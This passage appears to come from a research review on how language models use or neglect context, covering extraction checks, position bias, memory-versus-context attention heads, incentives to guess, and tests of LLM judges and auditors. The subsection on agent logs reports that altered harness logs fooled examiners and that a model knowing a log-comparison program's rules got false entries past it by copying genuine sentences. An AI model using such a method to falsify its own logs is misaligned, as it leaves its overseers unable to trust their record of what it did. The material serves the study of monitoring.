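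Current products don't reliably point to the right evidence either. In LlamaIndex's tests, the best system scored 85% for giving a correct value with the correct page, but only 46% for marking the exact words. The general models and coding agents didn't return locations by default. Checking quotations also can't catch values the model left out, because those values have no quotations to check.

### Two independent extractions

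Another check is to extract the data twice and send any disagreements to a person. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* describes a test with GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus in which accuracy was 94% when the two models agreed, compared with about 80% for single models. The hallucination rate fell from about 2.5% to 0.25%.

If two models each invented 2.5% of values independently, both would do so on about 0.06% of fields, and they would rarely invent the same value. The remaining 0.25% is several times higher, which suggests that models tend to invent values in the same fields. The two models in the orthopaedic test also shared weaknesses. On details of the patients and operations, neither model was fully correct in about 16% of fields, so a person choosing between their answers would have had no fully correct option there.

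Running one model repeatedly is a weaker check, because the form pushes the model to fill in empty fields every time. Kumar tested this with GPT-4o, which got 26.6% of 1,339 invoice fields wrong, and compared repeated runs with using two differently designed prompts. One prompt asked for each field in turn. The other asked the model to list the most prominent values on the invoice, which should make it less likely to invent a value for an empty field. A value that appeared only in response to the first prompt was therefore suspect.

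Kumar used AUC to measure how well each method separated right values from wrong ones. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct value gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. Agreement between five runs of the same prompt scored 0.744, and a classifier using only agreement between the two different prompts scored 0.828. Adding other signals, such as scan legibility, raised the score to 0.928. Legibility and other text-recognition signals reached 0.896 without any comparison of prompts, so many of the errors probably came from poor scans. The test set had only 267 fields.

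Megahed and colleagues added a second model from a different provider to their paper-classification tool, and a larger model to settle disagreements. The first two models agreed on 82% of the classifications that allowed only one answer, but 34% of the relevant papers still needed the larger model. How far a user can trust agreement between models also depends on the setup, so *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other* recommends measuring this again whenever the extraction method changes.

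Two extractions can also agree because both left out the same value. For long lists, a program that counts the rows in the original document could catch many of the incomplete outputs that LlamaIndex found, without a second model.

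## Theories of why models neglect their context

Researchers have several theories about why a model misses a sentence in the middle of a file, relies on its memory instead of a document, or invents a repair cost. Some theories attribute these errors to the network's design, and others to how developers train and grade the model. Most imply something about model size and input length, so readers can check them against the measurements in earlier sections.

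### How attention moves information

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. The network keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer updates these lists. In a step called attention, a layer gives a weight to each token so far and combines information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. If someone asks for the Mill Lane load limit, a high weight on "12 tonnes" carries that value to the position where the model writes its answer. Each layer has several attention heads, which set their weights separately and can pick out different information.

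Two features of the transformer's design affect which positions have the most influence. Causal masking lets a token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Residual connections add each layer's result to the list of numbers representing a token instead of replacing that list. The model predicts the next word from the list at the last position, so information from earlier in the prompt can reach that position only through attention.

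### A bias that exists before training

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) argues that these two features favour the start and end of a prompt even before training. A new network's random parameters make its attention weights roughly equal, so each token takes a plain average of itself and everything before it.

A three-token prompt is enough to show the effect. The table gives the share of the last position's contents that comes from each token.

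| Network | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, attention only | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two layers, attention only | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Two layers, half attention and half residual | 32% | 24% | 44% |

After one layer, half of token 2's contents come from token 1. When token 3 averages all three tokens again, it gets token 1's contents both directly and through tokens 2 and 3. The residual connection lets token 3 keep more of its own contents, so token 2 contributes the least.

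For long prompts, Chowdhury derives the influence of a token at position x as

ρ(x) = (1 − α)ᴴ δ(1 − x) + Σ C(H, r) (1 − α)ᴴ⁻ʳ αʳ (ln 1/x)ʳ⁻¹ / (r − 1)!

where

- x is the position, from 0 at the start of the prompt to 1 at the end
- H is the number of layers
- α is the share of each update that comes from attention
- r is the number of layers in which the information moves by attention, and the sum runs from r = 1 to H
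- C(H, r) is the number of ways to choose those r layers
- δ(1 − x) is a spike at the last token, for contents that stay in place through every layer

The logarithm grows without limit as x approaches 0, so repeated averaging favours the earliest tokens. The spike favours the last token, and neither effect favours the tokens in the middle.

To check the formula, Chowdhury took an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 network and measured how much a small change at each of 2,048 positions affected the output. The measurements had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the formula's predictions. The strongest position had about 100 times the effect of the weakest in the untrained network, and about 1,000 times in the trained version.

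The paper also describes a "dead zone" in the middle, where influence shrinks factorially as layers are added. That description fits only a network without residual connections. With 24 layers, such a network would give the midpoint about 10⁻²⁶ of the average influence, far from the measured ratio of 100 to 1.

### Position bias in trained models

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, start from the same two features but let the balance between them vary from layer to layer. They describe layer t by

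R⁽ᵗ⁾ = (1 − λₜ) I + λₜ A⁽ᵗ⁾,

where A⁽ᵗ⁾ is a table of how much each token draws on each earlier one, I leaves every token's contents in place, and λₜ is the share that comes from attention. Multiplying these tables together for all the layers predicts how much each position influences the output.

They measured λₜ in ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters and compared the predicted influence with the actual influence. Their error score is the average distance, as a fraction of the prompt's length, that the predicted influence would have to move to match the actual influence. The error was 0.09 with the measured values, 0.60 with λ fixed at one half and 0.62 with no residual connection.

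A fixed balance fails because the last token's advantage shrinks with every layer. If α is 0.1, the last token keeps 8% of its contents in place after 24 layers but only 0.02% after 80. The trained models, including one with 80 layers, still favoured recent tokens.

This theory describes trained models better, but it can't show how much of the bias comes from training, because it takes the values of λₜ from trained models. It also doesn't guarantee a U shape. Herasimchyk and colleagues construct a three-token case that satisfies their assumptions about masking and attention, but in which the middle token has about 84% of the influence.

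The results in Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, probably don't conflict with either theory, although they seem to. Masking should favour early tokens more as layers accumulate, but in four models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3 8B, recent positions became steadily more important with depth and early ones less important. However, the study measured how much the prediction depends on what each position holds at a given layer, not where that information originated. By the last layer, the prediction can depend only on the final position, which may hold information from the first word of the prompt.

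Rahimi and colleagues also found nearly identical patterns in ordinary and scrambled text, which is good evidence that the bias doesn't depend on meaning. However, their main test used windows of only ten words.

### Why a bias need not cause failures

None of these three studies tested whether models answer questions correctly. Chowdhury explicitly doesn't claim the bias is insurmountable, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link to retrieval failures for future work. Training can overcome the bias because attention weights are equal only at the start of training. A trained head can put nearly all its weight on one matching token, wherever it is.

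If the bias determined accuracy, models would do poorly on material in the middle of the context at every length and in any kind of text, since the formula uses only relative position. Larger models would often do worse than smaller ones, because they tend to have more layers. Measurements contradict both predictions. GPT-6 Astra retrieves passages almost perfectly from conversations of up to a million tokens, and most models in the Context Rot Evaluation did well on a problem placed in the middle of ordinary prose.

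The bias may still exist in the newest models, since nobody has published influence measurements for them. In weaker models, a small preference for one position might also decide which passage the model uses when several fit a question about equally well. This would be consistent with the failures among similar maths problems, but testing it would require measuring influence and accuracy on the same prompts.

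### Heads that copy and heads that recall

Position can't explain why a model ignores a sentence immediately before the question. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) looked for the cause in individual attention heads. For example, they told Pythia-1.4B that the capital of Poland is London, then asked for Poland's capital. Across about 63,000 such prompts, the model gave the city in the prompt 26% of the time and the real capital 43%.

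They then calculated how much each of the model's 384 heads added to the score of each city. "Memory heads" favoured the real capital and "in-context heads" favoured the city in the prompt. Multiplying the output of one memory head by −0.7 raised the share of answers that came from the prompt to 86% and cut the share from memory to 4%. Pushing the model towards memory was harder, and at best 50% of answers came from memory.

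That head seems to be specific to geography. When Yu and colleagues made the same change on a test with other kinds of facts, answers from memory and answers from context both became less common, so the head wasn't a general switch between the two.

*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) finds that attention heads that draw on memory conflict with those that draw on context in the later layers. Removing context heads increased the use of memory by 44.0%, and removing memory heads increased the use of context by 38.5%. The method worked across several models and kinds of fact.

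But *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) found that the same attention head in Gemma 2B can work against the context in one case and for it in another. Removing one head raised the probability of the context's answer by 13 points when the false claim was a single sentence, but lowered it by 17 points when the claim came in a fluent passage. Of the four heads whose removal most favoured the context in the single-sentence test, two had the opposite effect when removed in the fluent-passage test.

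Removing more attention heads doesn't always have a larger effect. With fluent passages, removing the three most helpful heads raised the probability of the memorised answer from 3% to 24%, but removing ten raised it only to 14%. Li and colleagues conclude that a head's role depends on what it receives from earlier layers. Memory and context compete inside the model, but engineers can't make it follow documents simply by removing a fixed set of "memory" parts.

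### What tips the balance

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the capitals experiment on 31 open-weight models and added five other kinds of fact. Larger models gave the memorised answer more often, with a correlation of 0.53 between size and memorisation. This is partly because small models often haven't memorised the answer. The Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't name the author of any book in the test, even with no false statement in the prompt.

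Other factors had large but often inconsistent effects:

- **Wording.** Qwen3-14B never gave the real capital when the prompt used a question-and-answer format. It gave it 95% of the time when the prompt ended with a phrase such as "Of course, the capital of Poland is".
- **Post-training.** This made memorised answers 13 points less common on average in Qwen3 but 21 points more common in the Instruct versions of Ministral 3.
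- **How well known the country is.** Memorised answers were clearly more common for well-known countries in 17 of the 31 models, but not in the two largest Qwen3 models.
- **Unrelated text.** Putting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised Pythia-2.8B's use of the statement from 29% to 93%. The same text lowered it by 39 points in a Ministral model.

Replacing the false sentence with a fluent passage had the most consistent effect, making all 31 models more likely to give the context's answer, by a median of 19 points. This result supports the idea that document quality matters, and it provides the comparison missing from Jeripity Venkata's attempt to reconcile the 2021 and 2024 studies. Repetition could explain part of the gain, though, if the passages restate the false claim. Stating the claim twice was enough to make every Pythia model follow it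 at least 85% of the time.

The competition theory predicts that larger models will override documents more often, because they have more facts to recall. That agrees with the results for T5 and for the models without post-training. The theory makes no clear prediction about context length. Extra text might weaken the influence of a statement in the context and make the model more likely to answer from memory, but Fouilhé and colleagues found effects in both directions at lengths up to 1,024 tokens. Their prompts gave no instruction about which source to use, so the results may not apply to prompts that do.

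### Training on longer windows

The length of text a model sees at once in training, called its window, may affect how much it memorises. *Information Abundance Paradox* describes an experiment in which models with 20 to 750 million parameters were trained on the same 10 billion tokens of long books, with only the window changed. At all four model sizes, scores on multiple-choice questions asked without documents peaked at windows of about 2,048 tokens and declined at longer ones.

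The proposed explanation is that a model has less reason to memorise something it can look up earlier in the same text. The paper backs this with a short proof. Let I_k(ρ) be the least information about the task that the parameters must hold to keep the error at or below ρ with a window of k tokens. For a longer window m,

I_m(ρ) ≤ I_k(ρ),

because a model with the longer window can always ignore the extra text and do what the other model does. This proves that the model *can* store less, but not that training will make it do so.

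Further experiments with Qwen3 support the explanation. The researchers fine-tuned the models with relevant documents in the prompt but updated only some of the parameters. Updating only attention made the models better at using helpful documents but easier to mislead with false ones. Updating only the feed-forward networks, which process each token separately and seem to store many facts, made the models more accurate without documents. The division between the two isn't strict, however, because the memory heads that Yu and colleagues found are part of attention.

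If the theory is right, models trained on long windows should follow documents more readily. Recent models do follow false sentences far more often than T5 did, but their training also emphasizes instructions much more, so window length may explain little of the difference. The decline appeared at every model size in the first experiment, but even 750 million parameters is tiny by current standards. Leading models have very long windows and know a great deal, so any loss of stored knowledge can't be severe at that scale.

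### Rewards for giving an answer

Roig's documents don't mention Abara, and the model has no memory of Abara's rent. If it invents a figure, it can't be misreading a passage or favoring its memory over the documents. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models keep making such guesses because training and grading reward them.

Most benchmarks create the same incentive to guess as the training rewards described earlier, because they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If they instead deducted c points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above c / (1 + c), which is 50% for a one-point deduction. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalising "I don't know", because a few extra hallucination tests can't outweigh all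 the tests that reward guessing.

Human preferences may add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the people who rate answers for training often prefer confident ones to hedged ones. Developers use those ratings to train reward models, which pass the preference on to the language model.

Kalai and colleagues also expect, on statistical grounds, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. This argument is less relevant to documents, because a careful reader can establish that Abara isn't in the files, whereas nobody can work out an unknown birthday. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test built on concepts that don't exist, found that models treat them much like rare real ones, so recognising that something is missing may be a separate difficulty.

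The incentive theory implies that size alone won't prevent fabrication and that training matters more. This fits the mixed results on size and the large differences between model families. The best evidence is PFaithBench's training experiment, in which rewarding "I don't know" when that was the right response greatly reduced over-answering. But reward for correct answers can't fully explain how models behave, because a model trained only on that would never decline to answer, and most models in Roig's experiment usually declined to invent an answer. Developers must already be teaching models to decline in some cases.

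Incentives alone also can't explain why GLM 4.6 fabricated answers much more often at 200K than at 128K, since its training was the same at both lengths. The model may have become less able to tell whether a fact was in the documents, and its training may have taught it to guess when unsure. Its accuracy on facts that were in the documents also fell sharply at 200K, which fits this explanation. Researchers could test it by training copies of one model with different penalties for wrong answers and comparing how their fabrication rates change with length.

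## Tests of models as checkers

A model that checks other work reads its own context, such as an exam answer and the answer key, or a report and its source documents. In several recent experiments, researchers made part of that context false or incomplete to test whether the checker would follow it.

### Grading against a reference answer

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on one of the simplest checking tasks, deciding whether a candidate answer to a question agrees with a given reference answer. The researchers then replaced the reference answers with wrong ones that conflicted with the models' parametric knowledge. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, they replaced Shere Khan with the actor Bing Russell.

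Each question had two candidate answers, one matching the original reference and one matching the swapped reference, which makes four pairings of reference and candidate. If the reference is Bing Russell, a judge that follows it should accept the candidate naming Bing Russell and reject the one naming Shere Khan. The table shows how often six of the judges gave the right verdict on science questions when the swapped reference was a random answer of the same type.

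| Reference | Candidate | Right verdict | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Qwen3 30B | Qwen3 30B, reasoning | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 4B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Accept | 96.3% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 100% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Original | Swapped | Reject | 97.6% | 95.2% | 97.4% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 96.7% |
| Swapped | Original | Reject | 85.5% | 91.8% | 83.9% | 74.6% | 91.2% | 24.0% |
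| Swapped | Swapped | Accept | 14.0% | 98.8% | 14.7% | 94.4% | 18.3% | 92.7% |

In the study's main results, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% with the swapped ones. (The breakdown by pairing implies 97.0% rather than 98.5%.) A judge that rejected every answer would score 50%, and GPT-4o came close to doing that. GPT-5's accuracy fell only slightly, from 97.6% to 95.3%.

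The weaker judges did understand the task. When the swapped reference was a wrong answer that the judge itself had given, the judge's accuracy was nearly the same as with the original reference. Judges also lost less accuracy when the replacements were plausible than when they were random. GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions fell by 49 points with random replacements and by 22 with plausible ones, such as a reference saying that Iceland is made of glaciers instead of volcanoes.

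Few real answer keys contain an answer as strange as Bing Russell. A conflict is more likely to occur because a fact has changed since the judge was trained, and Lee and colleagues found smaller losses on questions about fast-changing facts. The large losses with random swaps therefore probably overstate how often a judge would misgrade answers against an ordinary key.

### Whether a more capable judge does better

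Lee and colleagues conclude that the problem persists in more capable judges, and the results for open-weight models of different sizes support this conclusion. On science questions with random swaps, the 7B, 32B and 72B versions of Qwen 2.5 lost 42, 49 and 58 points. Llama 3.1 lost 48 points at 8B and 41 at 70B.

GPT-5 lost less than 3 points on each of the four sets of questions, with either kind of swap, which contradicts the study's statement that all the judges lost substantial accuracy. Its result shows that a judge can follow a reference it believes to be wrong, but not whether size helps, because GPT-5's size is unknown.

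Reasoning probably explains part of the difference. The 30B Qwen3 model lost 49 points without reasoning and 14 with it, but the reasoning and non-reasoning versions are separate releases with different post-training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. In the 4B model, the loss shrank only from 44 points to 40.

In the 4B model, reasoning mainly changed the type of mistake, from wrongly rejecting answers to wrongly accepting them. Without reasoning, the model usually rejected the false answer even when it matched the reference. With reasoning, it nearly always accepted that answer, but it also accepted the true answer 76% of the time, even though that contradicted the reference. It seems to have accepted any answer that either the reference or its own knowledge supported.

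Asking an ordinary model to write out its reasoning can make its verdicts less accurate. On science questions with random swaps, it raised GPT-4o's loss from 49 points to 66, so the model was right at most 34% of the time, which is worse than chance. The researchers read 50 cases in which written reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them GPT-4o had relied on its own knowledge over the reference. With plausible swaps, written reasoning reduced the loss slightly, from 22 points to 18. The better results of GPT-5 and the Qwen reasoning models therefore probably come more from their training than from the extra text they write.

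Explicitly telling GPT-4o to judge only by the reference cut its loss with random swaps from 49 points to 34, but worked examples didn't help.

### One-sided verdicts on mixed evidence

A fact-checking model can often give more than two verdicts. In AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims with evidence gathered by human annotators, the verdicts are supported, refuted, conflicting evidence and not enough evidence. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave four models 150 claims that the annotators had labelled as conflicting and counted how often each model judged them supported or refuted.

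One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted the claim for healthy people in general but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three older models refuted the claim with an average confidence of 96%.

The four newer models gave one-sided verdicts on 21% to 48% of the conflicting claims. Xu's prompt strongly steered them towards the "conflicting" verdict, with detailed criteria and three worked examples. With a prompt that only named and briefly described the four verdicts, the rates rose to between 59% and 64%.

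Xu then asked each model to list the evidence for and against a claim before giving its verdict. The table shows how this affected the rate of one-sided verdicts, and how often the model had listed evidence against the verdict it then gave.

| Judge | One-sided verdicts, no list | After listing the evidence | Of these, opposing evidence on its own list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 18% | 18 of 27 |
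| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 22% | 23 of 33 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 39% | 27 of 58 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 22% | 25% | 13 of 37 |

GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 had therefore usually found the opposing evidence, typically two items, before ruling against it. Better retrieval or a shorter context wouldn't fix these cases.

Making the list helped three of the four models, but not always because they got better at telling conflicting claims from one-sided ones. GPT-5.6 Terra gave one-sided verdicts on 17 fewer conflicting claims, but wrongly called 11 more one-sided claims conflicting. Only gpt-oss-120b improved without making more errors of that second kind.

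A majority vote among judges can override a correct warning. In 13 of 27 one-sided verdicts by the panel of older models, one judge had voted "conflicting" and the other two had outvoted it. Letting any single "conflicting" vote decide the verdict would have reduced one-sided verdicts from 19% to 10%, but it would have lowered accuracy on claims with one-sided evidence from 78% to 67%.

The labels are a serious weakness of this study. Two people reviewed 20 of the claims. One thought three should keep a "conflicting" verdict and the other thought two should, but they chose none of the same claims. Many readers would also say that the evidence refutes the mask claim, because the qualification concerns a small group of patients. A judge that lists opposing evidence and then rules against it may have weighed that evidence sensibly. The effect of the prompt's wording is more reliable than the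 error rates, because Xu compared the same claims under each wording.

### An incomplete record of amendments

Contracts, regulations and technical standards often replace earlier ones, so an answer can quote a document accurately and still be out of date. A company might give its LLM judge an amendment record listing which documents have been replaced. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tests what happens when that record has gaps.

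The researchers used 48 internet standards that newer standards had replaced. For each one, the judge checked an answer that cited the old standard after it had been replaced. The judge could read both documents' titles, dates and abstracts, but the researchers had removed sentences that stated the replacement, so the judge usually had to infer it. They then removed half of the replacements from the amendment record, so it listed those 24 old standards as "in force".

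The table shows how many of those 24 outdated citations each judge caught.

| Judge | Documents only | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | "In force", with a warning about gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. In nearly all the cases they missed, the judges passed the answer without objection. They missed most of the citations even though the statement "no replacement recorded" was true, so the drop didn't depend on a false statement.

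Following the record was reasonable, since nothing in the prompt suggested it was incomplete. With a complete record, three of the judges caught all 48 outdated citations and Gemma caught 47. The record also prevented false alarms about standards that a newer one had updated but not replaced. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 such citations when it had only the documents, and none when it had the record.

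How complete a record has to be depends on the judge. Suppose the judge catches every replacement that the record lists and a share r of those it omits. If the record omits a share g, the judge catches

1 − g(1 − r)

of all the outdated citations. GPT-5.5 caught 46 of 48 from the documents alone and 9 of 24 when the record had a gap. On these figures, a record would start to reduce its catches once it omitted about 7% of replacements. The threshold would be about 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and a little over a third for the other two, which caught fewer from the documents in the first place.

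Warning the judges about gaps restored most of the catches that three of them had lost, but it also brought back their false alarms. GPT-5.5 again wrongly flagged 8 of the 48 updated standards. The warning seems to have made these judges rely on the documents instead of the record, though weighing the two in each case would have worked best.

The reply format may explain why some gaps went unreported. When the researchers added a way to report that the record and the documents disagreed, Gemini 3.1 Pro used it for 14 of the 24 gaps. The other judges used it at most three times. Gemini had apparently detected many of the conflicts but had no suitable place to report them in the original format.

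The drop appeared again when Shah and colleagues removed a different random half of the replacements, but the two halves together cover only 36 standards. New internet standards also tend to repeat the title and abstract of the ones they replace. A contract amendment may look nothing like the original agreement, so a judge given only the documents might catch far fewer replacements.

### Earlier scores

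A judge's context may also contain an earlier judge's verdict when a system revises a text several times and keeps the old scores in the prompt. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a random prior score below the pass mark of 4.

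Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores in that condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the same texts 0.7 points lower on average and passed 22 percentage points fewer of them. The drop showed no steady trend with model size, averaging 0.25 points for a 3B Llama model, 0.01 for an 8B one and 0.03 for a 70B one.

The researchers found a similar effect in a classification task with a company's real data. Wrong earlier labels prevented 48% of the corrections judges would otherwise have made and turned about 10% of correct judgments into wrong ones. Telling a judge to disregard the earlier score didn't reduce the overall shift. The warning Shah and colleagues used may have worked better because it described a specific defect in the record and the judge could rely on the documents instead.

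### Auditors that read other agents' reports

When several AI agents work in sequence, an auditor may have to find where an error began. In *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026), six agents each represented one stage of a supply chain, from certifying raw materials to receiving goods at a shop. Arslan planted an error at one of the first five stages, such as a quantity that contradicted earlier figures. Each agent then filed a report, which could name the stage where it suspected the error had started. A different model acted as the auditor and had to identify where the error had actually started.

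When GPT-4.1 Mini ran the agents, the auditor was right 26% of the time when it read their reports and 64% of the time when it read the original documents. When Claude Haiku 4.5 ran them, the auditor was right 63% of the time with either source. The difference between reports and documents depended on whether the agents' suspicions were correct, as the table shows.

| Agents' model | What the auditor read | No agent named the true stage | An agent named the true stage |
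|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Reports | 4.1% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Reports without the suspected stage | 45.2% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Original documents | 60.3% | 76.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Reports | 8.7% | 80.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Reports without the suspected stage | 35.4% | 71.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Original documents | 69.4% | 69.1% |

When all the agents' suspicions were wrong, the auditor was right only 4% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among the five stages, because it nearly always chose a stage the agents had named. When Arslan deleted only the line naming the suspected stage, the auditor's accuracy in these cases rose to 45%. The reports had contained useful evidence, but the auditor had followed the agents' conclusions.

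Deleting that line barely changed overall accuracy with the Claude agents. It raised accuracy by 26.7 points in the 27% of cases where no agent had named the true stage, but lowered it by 9 points in the other 73%. Across all cases, that is a gain of about 7 points and a loss of nearly 7. With less reliable agents, the gain would be larger than the loss.

The main auditor was a 30-billion-parameter open-weight model, but stronger models also followed wrong suspicions. On the GPT-4.1 Mini reports that named only wrong stages, GPT-5 was right 5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 13.5%. Removing the suspected stage raised these rates to 28% and 52.5%.

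Arslan also tested the auditor on runs with no planted error. The auditor mostly repeated what the agents had reported. When every agent reported that all was well, it made no accusations in 7,996 runs. When an agent had raised a false alarm, it blamed an innocent company in 34% of the runs with GPT agents and 63% of those with Claude agents.

### Seeing the source

Many commercial checkers are given only a user's request and the answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measured how much this limits them. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a system replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't give enough information. The model judging this cautious answer found nothing wrong with it until it was also given the passages, one of which gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

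On one collection of claims with human labels, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 57% to 59% without the source and 78% to 80% with it. Having the source made much more difference than the choice of judge, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. In another test, judges given only the most relevant 11% of the source still found 98% of the errors they found with all of it.

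Giving judges a correct reference summary alongside a news article removed 82% of the improvement in precision (the share of complaints that were right) that the article had provided. A news story can have many good summaries, so the judges may have treated harmless differences from the reference as errors. A reference did help on questions with a single answer.

### Logs of an agent's work

Software agents run inside a program called a harness, which passes messages to the model, carries out the actions it requests and writes the log. An auditor who wants to know what the agent did usually has only that log. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran five harnesses on 14 programming tasks and asked three models to examine the logs.

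Sometimes a log is incomplete even though nobody has tampered with it. The widely used harness SWE-agent rejected replies in which the model requested several actions at once, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 had this or a similar omission, but their logs looked complete.

The examiners had to name the fault the agent had been working on and quote the evidence for their answer. They also had to classify each quotation as the agent's own account or as corroboration of it, such as test output. In a separate exercise, they looked for alterations in 115 original logs and in a copy of each that the researchers had changed in one place.

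| Examiner | Named the right fault | Evidence it called corroborated | Evidence that was corroborated | Altered logs flagged | Original logs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 87% | 69% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 96% | 41% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 94% | 48% | 49% | 20% |

The examiners were good at naming the fault but overrated their evidence by 18 to 55 points, even under a lenient standard. It counted anything other than the agent's own words as independent evidence, including test output that only the harness had recorded. A person who asked one of these models whether independent evidence supported its conclusion would often get a falsely reassuring answer.

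Human readers did no better at finding alterations. Three people read each log, and by majority vote they flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals. The changes were subtle because the researchers refined them until a strong model comparing the two versions side by side couldn't tell which was altered.

The researchers also kept a second log outside the harness and had a program compare the two. On 84 new runs, with all rules fixed in advance, the program found 64 of 66 alterations. It reported no invented or changed entries in the 84 original logs, although it correctly reported SWE-agent's missing replies in 15 of them.

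Simply giving the model examiners the second log hardly changed how often they named the right fault. The researchers didn't test whether it helped the examiners find alterations. The program could also miss false entries. A model with access to the program's rules could get a false entry past the original version by copying a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the log, and all 35 such attempts succeeded. A stricter version later blocked this method.

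### When a checker should follow its context

GPT-4o failed as a grader because it ignored the reference it was supposed to apply. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed outdated citations because it followed an incomplete record, and Arslan's auditor blamed the wrong companies because it followed other agents' suspicions. A model that followed its context more closely might get better at grading but worse at the other two tasks.

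Lee and colleagues suggest training judges on examples where they must follow the reference even when it contradicts what they learned earlier in training. This could help with grading, but nobody has tested such a judge on an incomplete amendment record. It might learn to follow whatever the prompt presents as authoritative.

Context-faithfulness is also not a clear goal when parts of the context disagree. In the amendment test, the context contained both the record and the documents that conflicted with it, so the judge had to contradict one of them. It helps to separate the standard a checker has to apply from the claims it has to test. A reference answer is normally the standard, but the checker should treat an earlier score or an agent's suspicion as a claim and compare it with the evidence.

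The prompts in these experiments didn't always make that distinction clear. Shah and colleagues' judges got no indication that the record might be unreliable until they got the warning. A developer can also avoid the problem by withholding claims that the checker doesn't need. Arslan suggests keeping agents' observations and conclusions in separate fields, so that an auditor can read the observations alone.

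Answer keys contain mistakes too, and a grader that follows a wrong key will mark correct answers as wrong. As with other documents, it would be safer for the grader to follow the key and flag any disagreement separately.

### How many flags are right

Even a fairly accurate checker will raise mostly false alarms if the faults it looks for are rare. Suppose 1% of items are faulty, and a checker flags 90% of the faulty items and 5% of the sound ones. Out of 10,000 items:

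- 100 are faulty, and the checker flags 90 of them
- 9,900 are sound, and the checker flags 495 of them

Only 90 of the 585 flags are right, or about 15%. In general, if p is the share of faulty items, s the share of those that the checker flags, and f the share of sound items that it flags, the share of flags that are right is

sp / (sp + f(1 − p)).

If 10% of the items were faulty, two thirds of the same checker's flags would be correct. If only 1% were faulty, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9% for half the flags to be correct.

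Most tests of checkers contain a much higher share of faults than real work does, so flags look more reliable in tests than they would be in use. In the study by Dai and colleagues, half the logs were altered. The table applies each examiner's measured rates to that mix and to one where 1% of logs are altered.

| Examiner | Flags that are right, half of logs altered | Flags that are right, 1% of logs altered |
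|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71% | 2% |

Gemini found the most alterations, but an auditor following up its flags would investigate about 50 logs for each altered one. A checker's error rates can also change with the material. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) found that safety classifiers, which screen text for harmful content, tend to miss more of it in longer inputs.

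False alarms do more damage when a system acts on them automatically. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its answers after feedback from a judge that couldn't see the instructions those answers had to follow. The share of requirements that the answers met fell from 84% to 70%. When they told the model to revise without giving it any feedback, the share rose to 87% instead.

A second check can remove many false alarms, but it helps less when both checkers make the same mistakes, as with repeated data extraction. In the example with 10,000 items, a second checker with the same error rates and fully independent mistakes would confirm 81 of the 90 correct flags and about 25 of the 495 false ones, so about 77% of the confirmed flags would be right.

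Small tests can't show that a checker's false-alarm rate is low enough to be useful when faults are rare. The program that compared two logs reported no invented or changed entries in 84 original logs, but its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.5%. At that rate, if 1% of logs were altered, only about a fifth of its flags would be right. The flags would at least be quick to check, because each one identifies the entry that differs.
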